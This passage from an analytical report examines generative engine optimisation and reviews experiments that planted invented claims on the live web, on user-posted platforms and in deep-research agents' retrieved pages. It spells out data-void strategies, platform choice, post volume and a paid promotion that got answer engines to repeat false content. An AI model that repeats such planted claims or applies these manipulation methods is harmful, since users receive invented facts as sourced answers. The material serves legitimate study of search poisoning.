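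When Aggarwal and colleagues added references to all five pages at once, Google's fifth result gained 115% in visibility on average, while the first lost 30%. They suggest that GEO could help small publishers who can't match a large company's links. It might, but Google's ranking contains some information about quality, and the rewriting cancelled part of the ranking's effect. The experiment didn't measure whether the fifth page deserved the extra visibility.

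### Why do pages go uncited?

Tian and colleagues began by studying why pages fail to be cited. They collected 949 pairs of pages in which an engine had retrieved both pages for the same query but cited only one. A language model compared the pages in each pair and labelled the earliest stage at which the uncited page had failed. Human annotators agreed with its labels on 84% of a sample.

- In 65.5% of pairs, the uncited page didn't contain what the query required. For example, a page about British tax returns can't answer a question about American deadlines.
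- In 23.6%, the engine couldn't read the page properly, often because the content depended on scripts or was buried in menus and other clutter.
- In 5.4%, the answer was there but badly presented, such as a single useful sentence after three pages of background.
- In the remaining 5.5%, the cause lay outside the page, such as a preference for a better-known source with the same facts.

If these labels are roughly right, most uncited pages don't have a style problem. The engine was usually correct not to cite them for that query, and publishers can fix many of the remaining uncited pages without writing anything persuasive.

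Tian and colleagues built a program, AgentGEO, that diagnoses a page in this way, makes a targeted edit, checks whether the engine now cites the page, and tries something else if it doesn't. They developed the edits on 20 queries per page and tested them on 40 others, so that a page couldn't succeed just by echoing one question. The citation rate rose from 56.6% to 79.5%. The edits changed about 5% of the text, versus 25% for the general rewriting methods. AgentGEO also helped when pages first had to get through a keyword search, raising the citation rate from 44% to 60% with 50 pages competing for ten places.

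On ChatGPT, the rate rose from 39% to 48% over 160 queries, a difference small enough that chance could explain some of it. Tian and colleagues also told ChatGPT to fetch the pages, so this test didn't involve ordinary retrieval.

Some pages remained uncited whatever AgentGEO changed. For example, it added course descriptions, prerequisites and learning outcomes to a university's page about its machine-learning course, but for the query "best online machine learning courses", the engine still cited Coursera, a large course platform. The case also shows a weakness in how Tian and colleagues measured faithfulness. They compared the wording and meaning of the edited page with the original, but a high similarity score doesn't show that the added prerequisites are correct.

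### Learning what an engine prefers

Other automated methods learn what an engine favours and rewrite pages to match, rather than looking for a fault in the page. AutoGEO, from *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025), has a language model compare pages that an engine treated differently, turn the differences into rules, and apply those rules to new pages. Its gains were up to 51% larger than those of the best earlier method. *IF-GEO* (2026) describes a system that reconciles the edits that different queries call for.

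Sourirajan and colleagues' system also reads the competing pages. It chooses from 15 edits, which can be combined in 32,768 ways. For each training page, a search procedure tried up to 50 combinations and recorded how much of the answer the page gained. A small language model then learned to choose a combination based on the text of the page and the competing pages. The system raised a page's share of the answer from 20.0% to 32.6%.

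Rewriting lowered two other scores given by a language model acting as judge. Faithfulness to the original source fell from 8.29 to 4.90 and accuracy of attribution from 6.15 to 4.18, while coverage of the key points rose from 6.60 to 7.48. Sourirajan and colleagues point out that the two scores that fell measure departure from the original, so a true addition lowers them as much as an invented one. This is a fair defence, but it also means nobody knows how much of the new material was true. Shortening the page did much less harm. It halved the length, raised the page's share to 23.4% and left faithfulness at 7.99.

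These systems are hard to compare because some may rewrite a whole page while others may only add a few words. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Last Choice*, warn that a higher score can reflect greater freedom to edit rather than a better method. They propose that every test specify which parts of a page a method may change and what it must preserve.

Some researchers build accuracy into the target. *From Experience to Skill* (2026) describes a group of cooperating AI agents whose score includes faithfulness, and reports that forcing in keywords can lower it. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engines* (2026), by contrast, simulates a contest between publishers and an engine. Its supplier prompts instruct the model to drop "generic writing-quality advice that does not specifically raise citation probability", as a publisher who cares only about citations would.

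AutoGEO's rewriting may improve answers in some respects. In Tian and colleagues' tests with GPT-4.1 mini, pages it had rewritten led to slightly clearer answers, and the share of citations that support the text they accompany (citation precision) rose from 49% to 57%. But this check compares the answer with the rewritten page, so if the rewriting added a false figure and the answer repeated it, the citation would still count as correct.

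### Does ranking still track quality?

*CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of Goodhart's law in this setting. It simulates 20 rounds in which publishers rewrite their pages to suit a fixed ranking model. In each round, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked the pages, and a statistical model identified the five features, out of 25, that best separated the top tenth from the rest. GPT-5.4 mini then rewrote some of the other pages to resemble the top tenth on those features. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged quality separately, and its judgements agreed moderately well with human ratings.

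Average quality barely changed in several of the six domains and rose in retail. But the correlation between a page's quality and its resemblance to the winning pages fell in all six. It dropped from 0.20 to 0.10 for web questions and from 0.16 to 0.06 for news. When the researchers targeted random features instead, the correlation stayed about the same for retail and debate and fell by only 0.04 for news, so rewriting alone doesn't explain the decline.

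This is almost exactly the effect Strathern described. The features of winning pages became less useful for finding good pages, although the pages themselves didn't get worse. But those features were only weakly correlated with quality from the start, so they had little predictive value to lose. The simulation also limited dishonesty by instructing the rewriting model to preserve facts, though an audit still found fabrication in 3.4% of the rewrites.

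### Real evidence and imitated evidence

A statistic helps a reader if it comes from a measurement. *VoteGEO-Bench* (2026), a test of GEO on election questions, defines its statistics method as inserting persuasive numbers, such as percentages and growth rates, and changing only the sentences that receive them. The method doesn't require the numbers to come from a measurement. One example from Aggarwal and colleagues adds "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement" to an article about automation, without a source, and the article's visibility rises by 65.5%. *Generative Search Optimization*, a guide by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, warns against misleading quotations, but its advice on statistics includes the sentence "Addition of fake data is expected if it helps generate responses".

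Martinez proposes four tests for separating optimisation from manipulation. The facts and their qualifications must remain true, and any statistics, reviews and references must be verifiable. The page must not contain hidden instructions to the model. It must also disclose its commercial purpose and treat competitors fairly. Whether an edit passes depends on the edit itself, not on the technique used. ErgoChair passes if it takes "holds 150 kg" from a laboratory report and links to the report, but fails if a rewriting model adds the same words because competing pages list a maximum load, even though the engine may receive an identical sentence.

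The case for GEO is stronger than its reputation suggests. Putting the answer near the top, removing clutter, naming the model and its dimensions, and linking to a real test all help Alice as well as the engine. Of the nine original methods, simpler language had the largest effect on the citation rates that Tian and colleagues measured. A small manufacturer with a good chair and a badly built website has good reason to make these changes, many of which need to be made only once.

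The case against GEO concerns what happens once every competitor's page is clear and readable. Clarity then no longer gives anyone an advantage, so any further gain has to come from something else. A company can pay for another durability test or have a language model write a sentence that sounds like a test result. The sentence costs almost nothing, and Pradhan and Goley found that models give impossible statistics nearly as much weight as valid ones. GEO is therefore most likely to improve pages that still have ordinary faults. Once those are fixed, its effect depends on whether anyone checks the evidence.

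### Visibility scores are proxies too

Companies that buy GEO services usually judge them by a visibility score, such as the percentage of AI answers that cite or name the company. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) notes that these scores typically come from one batch of queries run once, although the same query can return different sources each time.

*Don't Measure Once* (2026) reports that an engine's sources for the same prompt on consecutive days had an overlap score of 0.34 to 0.42. Two lists of ten pages with that score share only five or six. According to Martinez, runs within the same 24 hours differed about as much, so changes on the web can't be the main reason for the variation. Brand names were somewhat more stable, at 0.45 to 0.59. *Don't Measure Once* recommends at least seven runs per prompt per day to track brands and eight to track sources.

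Even eight runs of one prompt give only a rough estimate of how often a page is cited. If ChatGPT cites a page 40% of the time, the standard error after eight independent runs is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 8), or about 17 percentage points. To detect a rise from 40% to 50% with reasonable confidence, an agency would need nearly 400 runs before the edit and as many after it. Averages over many prompts and days are much steadier, as Chen and Koudas's 90 days of data showed.

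The answers a score leaves out can affect it as much as chance does. Martinez reports that ChatGPT didn't search the web in 57.8% of runs in the same data. Suppose that when it does search, it retrieves a page 40% of the time and cites it in half of those cases. The page would then be cited in about 8% of all answers, but a dashboard that ignores answers without citations would show 20%.

A precise score would still be a proxy for what the client wants, which is usually customers. An agency paid according to the score could also raise it by choosing prompts that already favour the client. Few studies have measured the effect of optimisation on visits. Martinez describes one by Watanabe and Nakayashiki, in which visits from ChatGPT to a website grew 5.7-fold after the owners optimised some of its pages. Visits to the pages they hadn't optimised grew 3.5-fold, because more people were using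 ChatGPT. The estimated effect of the optimisation was a 1.8-fold increase, but a placebo test couldn't rule out chance.

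## How easily does planted content reach AI answers?

Most tests of page rewriting gave the page to the model and measured what the model did with it. Somebody who wants to spread an invented claim also has to get an engine to retrieve it. The chance of success is therefore a product of two factors:

P(claim in the answer) = P(engine retrieves it) × P(claim in the answer, if retrieved)

In 2026 two research teams tested answer engines end to end by publishing harmless, made-up information on the live web and asking the engines about it. The engines often repeated it, sometimes within a day. But most of the invented topics had no competing pages, so the planted pages were much easier to retrieve than a false claim about a well-known subject would be.

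### How do people exploit data voids?

Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd described data voids, topics with little or no reliable content, in a 2019 report on ordinary search engines. Whoever publishes the first page about an unknown term has nobody to outrank. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* applies their five strategies for finding or creating voids to answer engines:

- **Breaking news.** People search for a sudden event before reporters have established the facts. After the mass shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, false claims blaming left-wing groups went online before any official information did.
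- **Strategic new terms.** Someone coins a phrase, publishes pages about it and encourages people to look it up.
- **Outdated terms.** People go on searching for an old expression after reputable writers have stopped using it.
- **Fragmented concepts.** Two names for one thing lead to separate sets of pages. In 2018 searches for "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" at first returned different clusters of results.
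- **Problematic queries.** A question contains a false or loaded premise that reputable sources haven't addressed in those words.

Filling a void with planted content achieves little unless people ask about the topic, so manipulators also "prime" their targets to ask. For example, someone in a parents' forum might praise an invented supplement and urge others to look it up. A list of search results would show a parent that all the sources are obscure blogs, but an answer engine's confident summary may hide this.

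### One page for each of 56 voids

For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, researchers at New York University Abu Dhabi made up 56 harmless claims and published one page about each. One page explained why the small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red. Twenty-five days later, the team asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each claim in three tones (neutral, excited and sceptical), which produced 504 answers. The questions contained the invented term or premise, so the test assumed that users had already been primed with it.

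The researchers counted an attempt as successful if the answer cited the page, used its content without a link or listed it among the sources. This happened in 156 answers (31%), 144 of which cited the page. The success rate varied greatly with the kind of website.

| Website | Pages | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than six years old, with links from other sites | 20 | 78% | 38% | 52% | 56% |
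| New, submitted to Google by hand | 21 | 14% | 43% | 30% | 29% |
| New, not submitted | 15 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each row covers different claims, so the claims may explain part of the difference. The pages in the last row probably failed because the engines' search systems hadn't found them. Without those pages, the success rate would have been 42%, so the 31% average depends partly on how the researchers divided their pages among the three groups.

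The design of the page seemed to matter much less. Of the 56 pages, 46 had all five features that the same researchers had linked to retrieval or citation on ordinary web pages, and ten had none. The researchers found no significant difference in success between the two groups, though they could only rule out a doubling of the odds, not a smaller effect. The result is plausible, since a page with no rivals doesn't need these features to stand out.

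Claims attached to recent events did best and loaded questions did worst, perhaps because they make the models more cautious. Results also varied widely within each strategy. For example, a page about green jackets at a summit in New Delhi succeeded in all nine answers, while one about a fictional spice at a food fair in Dubai succeeded in none.

Asking sceptically did little to keep planted content out of answers. The success rate was 34% for excited questions, 31% for neutral ones and 28% for sceptical ones, and these differences could be due to chance. Of the 149 answers that cited or used a planted page, 40 (26.8%) expressed some doubt about it, such as by calling the claim unverified. These warnings were more common for sceptical questions (41%) than for neutral ones (16%). Answers with warnings still counted as successes, and 22% of all answers cited or used a planted page without any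 warning.

### Posts on sites that engines already cite

Someone who wants to plant a claim doesn't need their own website. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) looked for sites that answer engines cite often and that let ordinary users publish. In March 2026 they put 120 questions to ten engines, six of them Chinese, and collected 17,211 citations. On average, 12.7 of each engine's 20 most-cited sites accepted posts from ordinary users. They then tried to open accounts and publish on 22 platforms. Fifteen posed no more than moderate obstacles to either step, and 18 reviewed posts within minutes or without a visible delay.

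If an engine favours a site because its pages have been useful before, it is using the site's record as a proxy for the quality of the next post. A new account on a popular platform can therefore benefit from a reputation that other users earned.

Liu and colleagues tested this in April 2026 with 27 articles, nine on each of three topics: an invented engineering protocol, an invented keyboard, and whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. The articles contained made-up names and figures that had not appeared in the engines' earlier answers or in web searches, so they could serve as markers. Over the next seven days, 176 of 1,004 answers (17.5%) cited one of the articles and 75 (7.5%) repeated a marker.

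Eight of the ten engines cited the articles about the invented protocol. Doubao, owned by ByteDance, did so on the first day, while ChatGPT took three to five days. Qwen and DeepSeek never cited them. Liu and colleagues also report much higher rates, such as 94% for Grok, but these include only answers from the day an engine first cited an article onward. They measure how regularly an engine cites a planted article once it has found one, and they exclude Qwen and DeepSeek.

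The researchers repeated the test with ten more inventions, including a snack shop, a theme park and a television show. They planted three posts about each, on platforms that had worked well in the first experiment, then asked all ten engines about each invention every day for a week. Of the 2,100 answers, 680 (32.4%) cited a planted post and 604 repeated a marker. The citation rate for individual inventions ranged from 0% to 58%. The only one at 0% was a scented storage box, whose name the engines seem to have mistaken for something else.

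For five little-visited travel destinations, Liu and colleagues published pairs of articles with conflicting details, one on a site that AI search engines often cited and the other on a site that they rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited site always appeared in answers first. Among the rarely or never cited sites, the most successful needed 20 posts before one appeared in any engine's answers, and 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site got no citations within a week.

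The WordPress result comes from one site and one topic. Private websites can work, since the Abu Dhabi team got many citations with theirs. That team could wait longer, and its successful pages were on an established site or on new sites it had submitted to Google.

**Number of posts.** On one platform, one post about an invention led to 24 citations across the ten engines, while 20 posts about another invention led to 128, about five times as many. Because each number of posts was tested with a different invention, differences between the inventions may also have affected the result.

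Liu and colleagues deleted the 27 original articles after 11 days. Citations fell, but four days later Doubao was still citing the deleted articles about the protocol.

The researchers also bought a promotion from a company that sells visibility in AI answers. They posed as scientists seeking publicity for a paper and paid $14 to promote an invented imaging technique. Within 28 minutes of the payment, the vendor had published 13 posts on five platforms. An hour later, Doubao cited one of them and repeated its invented terms. This single purchase shows that such an order can work, but not how often.

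### A few words on a page that agents keep finding

Deep-research agents run many searches for one question and write a long report from the results. Reading many pages may not protect them from a single false one. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found that different questions on a topic often lead to the same pages, including some that anyone can add to.

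Three researchers at Cornell Tech asked three open-source agents 176 questions on 11 topics. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved were user-generated content, which is text that ordinary account holders post on sites such as Reddit or YouTube. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 questions comparing products.

Zhang and colleagues considered it unethical to post false recommendations on real sites, so they simulated the attack. The agents searched Google as usual. The researchers' software added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the extract an agent received from a particular user-generated page, but only if the agent's own search had found that page.

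| Agent | Retrieved the altered page | Named the invention, if it retrieved the page | Named the invention, all reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The last column is the product of the other two. The 38% to 51% range highlighted in the paper's abstract comes from the middle column, so it overstates how often one altered page would affect a report.

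In another test, the researchers altered three pages per topic and gave the agents entire Reddit threads instead of short extracts. The promotional text made up less than 4% of what the agents retrieved, but the invented item still appeared in 18% to 31% of reports. A third test used 460 questions about dietary supplements and similar substances, many of which have little evidence behind them. One agent named a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports.

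Commercial products may differ greatly in how exposed they are. Zhang and colleagues asked Gemini Deep Research and OpenAI's equivalent the same 176 questions without altering anything. User-generated pages made up 12.1% of Gemini's citations but only 0.4% of OpenAI's (three of 748). The low figure suggests that results from the three open-source agents, which all ran on the older model GPT-4o-mini, may not apply to every product. It doesn't prove that OpenAI's agent is safe, because the agent may read such pages without citing them.

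The experiment doesn't fully support the headline of 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*. A real comment has to get past Reddit's moderators and spam filters and appear in the part of the page that the agent reads, but the simulation assumed both. Triedman says in the article that language models "export their trust to external content moderation", so the risk depends partly on how well volunteers moderate other companies' sites.

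### A hot-dog champion and an invented disease

In February 2026 the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a page about the technology journalists who are best at eating hot dogs. The page ranked Germain first, based on a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist. It was on a personal website that gets little traffic, Germain said in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

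Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) quotes Germain's account of what followed. Less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT, the Gemini app and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the ranking, though their answers sometimes included a note that the page might be a joke. Anthropic's Claude wasn't fooled. The post's title is slightly misleading, because the page almost certainly reached the answers through live web search, not the models' training data.

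This was an almost pure data void. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, Google's trend data for the topic was a flat line because hardly anyone had ever searched for it. Other pages soon filled the void. On the day of the Schneier on Security post, a reader commented that Grok now described Germain's page as a deliberate fake and mentioned the press coverage. One reader's test is weak evidence, but it suggests that an engine can correct itself once other pages explain the hoax.

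The second case involved medicine and lasted much longer. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, led a team that invented a skin condition called bixonimania. Its supposed causes were staring at screens for too long and rubbing one's eyes too much, according to Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*, drawing on an article in *Nature*, reports that in early 2024 the team published two blog posts and uploaded two fake studies to a preprint server, a site for research that other scientists haven't yet reviewed.

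Bixonimania, the subject of the fake studies, began to appear in popular AI tools' answers within weeks, according to OSnews. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström calls preprints "academia's sort of tabloids" and says she hadn't expected AI systems to take them so seriously.

The preprint server no longer hosts the two studies, but Gadget Review's *AI Chatbots Confidently Diagnosed a Disease That Doesn’t Exist* reports that in March 2026 ChatGPT called bixonimania made-up but still occasionally described it as a "proposed subtype". After two years, the claim could have entered the model's training data as well as its search results, and the published accounts don't separate the two routes. They also don't include how often the chatbots repeated the claim, so the case is best treated as an example of how long an invented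 claim can last.

### What happens when real pages compete?

Germain's hot-dog contest, bixonimania and nearly all of the 56 Abu Dhabi claims had no competing sources. Ahdritz and Kleiman found that models often repeat an unreliable text when they have no other source. A high success rate in such cases is therefore weak evidence that someone could overturn a well-documented fact.

The three topics in Liu and colleagues' first experiment allow a rough comparison. People had already written a great deal about whether AI will replace junior programmers. The keyboard was fictional, but some questions about it involved comparisons and purchase decisions, where it probably competed with real keyboards.

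| Topic | Engines that cited an article | Answers that cited an article | Answers that repeated a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented protocol | 8 of 10 | 129 | 66 |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 31 | 4 |
| AI and junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 16 | 3 |

The last column includes only markers that appeared after an engine had begun citing the articles. If the 1,004 answers were spread evenly over the topics, about 39% of those on the protocol cited a planted article, compared with 9% on the keyboard and 5% on programmers. Only about 1% of the answers about programmers repeated an invented name or figure. Liu and colleagues warn that the topics also differed in other ways, so competition may not explain the whole gap. Still, nine articles on often-cited sites had very little influence on a question that many other people had written about.

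One page in the Abu Dhabi study attached a nonsensical claim about an acrylic-nail business to the heavily reported Epstein case. It influenced one of nine answers, although breaking news was otherwise the most successful strategy. A single page is weak evidence, particularly when its claim is so absurd.

**Adding a name to a list.** The Cornell simulation is less reassuring, because the web already had plenty of pages on many of its topics, such as Mexican restaurants in Austin. When Zhang and colleagues added an invented restaurant to one Reddit page, an agent recommended it alongside real ones. A planted recommendation like this doesn't contradict the real pages, so they offer little protection against it.

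How often the agents repeated planted content depended on the product. When they had retrieved the altered page, 45% to 100% of their reports named an invented roadside-assistance service, depending on the agent, but at most 30% named an invented cryptocurrency. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may be more sceptical of unknown cryptocurrencies.

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether misleading documents could make agents reach a false conclusion even when the agents had access to real evidence. They took 100 research tasks from an existing benchmark, chose a false conclusion for each and generated documents that supported it. They added these documents to the material available to two open-source agents and ran each agent with three different models. They counted an attempt as successful only if the agent's report endorsed the false conclusion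 as its own.

Without the misleading documents, no report reached the false conclusion. With one, an average of 54.7% did, and with five the rate was only slightly higher, at 58.3%. As Schuster and colleagues found with repeated claims, models don't reliably favor real evidence just because it comes from better sources.

The standard documents in this experiment looked like academic papers from prestigious institutions. With three documents per task, these papers misled the agents in 61% of reports, and social-media posts did so in 37.5%. Papers from low-authority institutions succeeded in 46%. These differences suggest that Zhang exaggerates in 404 Media's article when saying that language models treat a random Reddit comment and a government article almost the same.

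Timing also mattered. The agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when they saw the documents before starting their research, and in 85.5% when they saw them just before writing. Zhu and colleagues suggest that further research gives an agent a chance to find evidence against a false claim. If so, competing pages do help, provided the agent reads them after the false one.

Gemini Deep Research was also vulnerable, though less so to a single document. It adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three. The rate was 8% when the three documents came from low-authority institutions. The researchers had to supply the documents as local files, and an agent may give more weight to a file from its user than to a page it finds online.

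These results are the strongest evidence that AI agents can accept false content over real sources, but they concern only the second factor in the product. The researchers gave the agents the documents, so the experiment doesn't show how often an agent would find such a document among thousands of real ones. The 54.7% average also combines two kinds of false conclusions. Authoritative evidence directly contradicted some of them, while others rested on a method, event or finding that doesn't exist. The second kind can fill a small void in a well-covered subject, because nobody has written a page denying a study that was never done.

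None of these experiments tried to overturn a well-established fact in a live answer engine. The Abu Dhabi researchers point out that a fair comparison must keep the topic as constant as possible, since some topics are much easier to exploit than others. Such a comparison could also mean publishing false information about subjects such as vaccines.

A seller rarely needs to overturn an established fact to influence an AI answer. When ErgoChair launches a new chair, the only pages about it may be ErgoChair's own and those it has paid for. If Alice asks whether that chair is good for a bad back, there is a data void that the company can fill before any independent reviewer has tested the chair. If she asks for the best office chair, ErgoChair faces competition, but it only has to get onto the list.

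## How much of what AI systems cite was made to be cited?

Nobody knows, because no study has measured it. Researchers have counted pages that language models wrote and answers that repeat false claims, and journalists often treat both counts as measures of manipulation. But a page can be AI-written, false or made to be cited without being the other two. Germain wrote the false hot-dog page by hand to get it into AI answers. A hospital might write an accurate page about knee surgery for patients and use a language model to tidy it. ErgoChair's specialist might set out the chair's true dimensions in whatever format ChatGPT seems most likely to cite.

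Purpose is the hardest of the three to measure. A detector can examine the text and a fact-checker can check the claims, but a page usually doesn't show why it was published. A summary at the top, for example, helps a hurried reader as much as a language model, and most commercial pages are meant for both. Researchers need evidence of intent from outside the page, such as an order placed with a vendor, a pattern across many accounts or an admission by the publisher.

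Tang and colleagues measured how often answer engines cited a Chinese promotional network, but they asked only questions that the network targets. No equivalent figure exists for the questions people ordinarily ask.

### AI-written pages among the citations

For *Synthetic Sources?*, two researchers at Northwestern University asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment that people had typed into other AI systems. The engines cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers could extract the text of 19,154. They ran these through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Pangram classed 3,056 (16%) as likely or highly likely to be AI-generated. The researchers left out another 283 that it labelled only "possibly AI".

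The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's figure is a share of all the pages it cited, including those the researchers couldn't read. Among readable pages it would probably be nearer 10%.

Most of the AI-classed pages came from sites that the engines rarely cited. The 25 most-cited sites received 24% of all citations but supplied only 2.9% of these pages. Some of the AI-classed pages were on respectable sites, including PubMed Central, the US government's archive of medical papers, where a scientist may have used a language model to polish a paper about a real study. The researchers didn't check whether any of the pages were accurate, so the 16% doesn't measure how much of the cited material was false.

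It isn't an exact measure of AI writing either, because detectors make mistakes. Suppose AI wrote a share p of the pages, the detector misses a share m of those, and it wrongly flags a share f of the human-written ones. Then

flagged share = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

and therefore

p = (flagged share − f) / (1 − m − f)

The researchers tested Pangram on 200 human texts from before ChatGPT, and it flagged none of them. They also tested it on 105 recent articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material, and it missed 33 (31.4%).

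| Human pages wrongly flagged | AI pages missed | Implied share of AI-written pages |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 16% |
| 0% | 31.4% | 23% |
| 1.5% | 31.4% | 22% |
| 5% | 31.4% | 17% |

The second row uses both test results as reported. The third allows for the small sample, since a detector that wrongly flags 1.5% of human texts still has about a 5% chance of flagging none in 200. The fourth is a guess at how the detector might perform on less familiar material, because the 200 texts were research abstracts, Wikipedia pages, Reddit posts and news articles, while many of the cited pages were niche sites about health or the environment.

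The researchers treat 16% as a lower bound, which is reasonable because the true share would be lower only if Pangram wrongly flagged more than about 6% of human-written pages. The 23% is less certain because nobody confirmed that AI had written all 105 articles.

### How much of the web is AI-written?

By August 2026, about 24% of web pages contained text that a language model had written or edited, according to the best current estimate for the web as a whole, from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026). The share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. Visokay, Pan and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, covering January 2019 to August 2026. They used two detectors and corrected for the errors of both, partly by checking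 how often the detectors flagged pages from before 2022, when almost no page could have contained AI-generated text.

| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| All | 24% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |
| Sites with the highest PageRank (top 0.001%) | 11.6% |
| Sites with the lowest PageRank (bottom 90%) | 27.5% |

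The last two rows suggest that links still carry some information about how a page was produced, though a page on a top site can also be AI-written.

These figures cover old and new pages together. The AI-written share must be higher among new pages, because the total is rising, but how much higher depends on how quickly pages are replaced. The total averaged about 17% between January 2025 and August 2026. If half the pages in the archive were new each year, AI would need to have written or edited about a third of them (17 + 8.1/0.5) to produce the observed rise. If only a quarter were new, it would need to be about half. This rough calculation assumes that nobody used AI to rewrite older pages, though some owners surely did.

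Direct studies of new pages cover only parts of the web. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles that American newspapers published in summer 2025. The audit found signs of AI use in about 9% of them, mostly in small local outlets. They also cite the marketing firm Graphite, which found that the AI share of new English-language articles rose sharply, then stayed level from early 2025 to early 2026. The AI share of all pages grew faster, although a level share among new pages should have slowed its growth. The extra growth may have come from pages that aren't articles. Sites with few links, such as those of small businesses and local organisations, accounted for 79% of the increase since 2021.

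AI writing is less common among cited pages (16% to 23%) than among English-language pages in general (32.8%). Answer engines often cite government sites, where AI writing is rare, and the audit's questions covered only three topics, so the difference doesn't show that the engines recognise AI writing and avoid it.

### Lists, forums and the GEO trade

A self-ranking list is a "best of" page on which the publisher places its own product first, and a company can write one without AI. The commercial motive is unusually plain, although many such lists may have been written for Google's ordinary results. *Do Self-Promotional “Best” Lists Boost ChatGPT Visibility?* (Allsopp, 2025) examined the sources behind 750 ChatGPT answers that recommended software, products or marketing agencies. Blog posts listing recommendations, most of them by third parties, made up 43.8% of the sources. In 34% of the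 answers about software, ChatGPT used a list from the website of a company it recommended. The figure for products was only 4%, since a shoe company, for example, is unlikely to recommend a rival's shoes. On Google, 169 of 250 results pages for searches like "best CRM software" included a list whose publisher ranked itself first.

The 750 answers had 26,283 sources, or about 35 each. If a third of the answers each had one such list among their sources, these lists would make up about 1% of all the sources.

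Wells (2026), in *Self-promotional listicles analysis*, gives a higher figure of about 11%, based on 232,000 citations in answers to questions about software between December 2025 and February 2026. ChatGPT's rate was 3.6%, while Google's AI Mode and Perplexity were both slightly above 10%. The sample consisted entirely of lists, so the figure means about one in ten citations of lists, although Wells describes it as one in ten citations in AI search. The analysis also counted any list on which a company recommended its own product, whether or not the product came first. The rate did not clearly decline over the 12 weeks, though Wells mentions a study in which citations of lists in general had fallen in some niches.

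These lists may not help the companies that publish them. The search consultant Lily Ray argues that Google may treat a small company's list as a vote for the competitors on it and leave the company itself out of the answer (*Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*).

**Forums.** Posts that pose as the opinions of ordinary users are harder to recognise. In June 2026 the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit community about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. According to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, the moderators said that sellers were covertly promoting these products there so that AI chatbots would pick up the posts. OECD's *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs* (2026) records the case as an AI incident,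 but it relies on press coverage and so adds little independent evidence. (The OECD labels its summary of the case as AI-generated, so an AI-written page can also be a warning about manipulation.)

Nobody has published a count of how many of these posts chatbots cited. According to The Next Web's *Reddit fights AI marketing ‘slop’ with its own AI*, Reddit says its AI catches 25,000 spammy posts a day, but that spam isn't necessarily aimed at chatbots. Media Marketing's *Reddit’s problem is no longer ordinary spam but marketing written for chatbots* reports that some of one company's posts appeared in ChatGPT's answers within a day, before Reddit removed them.

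Companies that sell GEO services describe a fairly standard process. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reconstruct it in *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* from the websites and blogs of Profound, Goodie, AirOps and AthenaHQ. The vendor's software repeatedly asks answer engines about a topic and records which sites they cite. A language model then writes many texts, each matched to a question users might ask. The vendor places these texts on the client's site and on outside platforms such as Reddit, checks which ones the engines use, and adjusts the next batch.

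Liu and colleagues paid just $14 for a promotion, while Media Marketing reports that investors valued Profound at more than $1 billion in February 2026. That valuation reflects what investors expect the company to earn, and is weak evidence of how many pages the industry has produced or how many of them AI search engines have cited.

Most of the figures on this trade come from companies with a commercial interest in it. Allsopp works for Ahrefs and Wells for Peec AI, which both sell tools for tracking visibility in AI answers. These firms gain when clients believe that answers are easy to influence, and they choose which prompts to study. Their results have some value. Wells advises against self-promotional lists despite finding that engines still cite them, and Allsopp sorted many of the pages by hand. But they studied software and shopping questions, where promotional pages are especially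 common, so their percentages probably don't apply to AI answers in general.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

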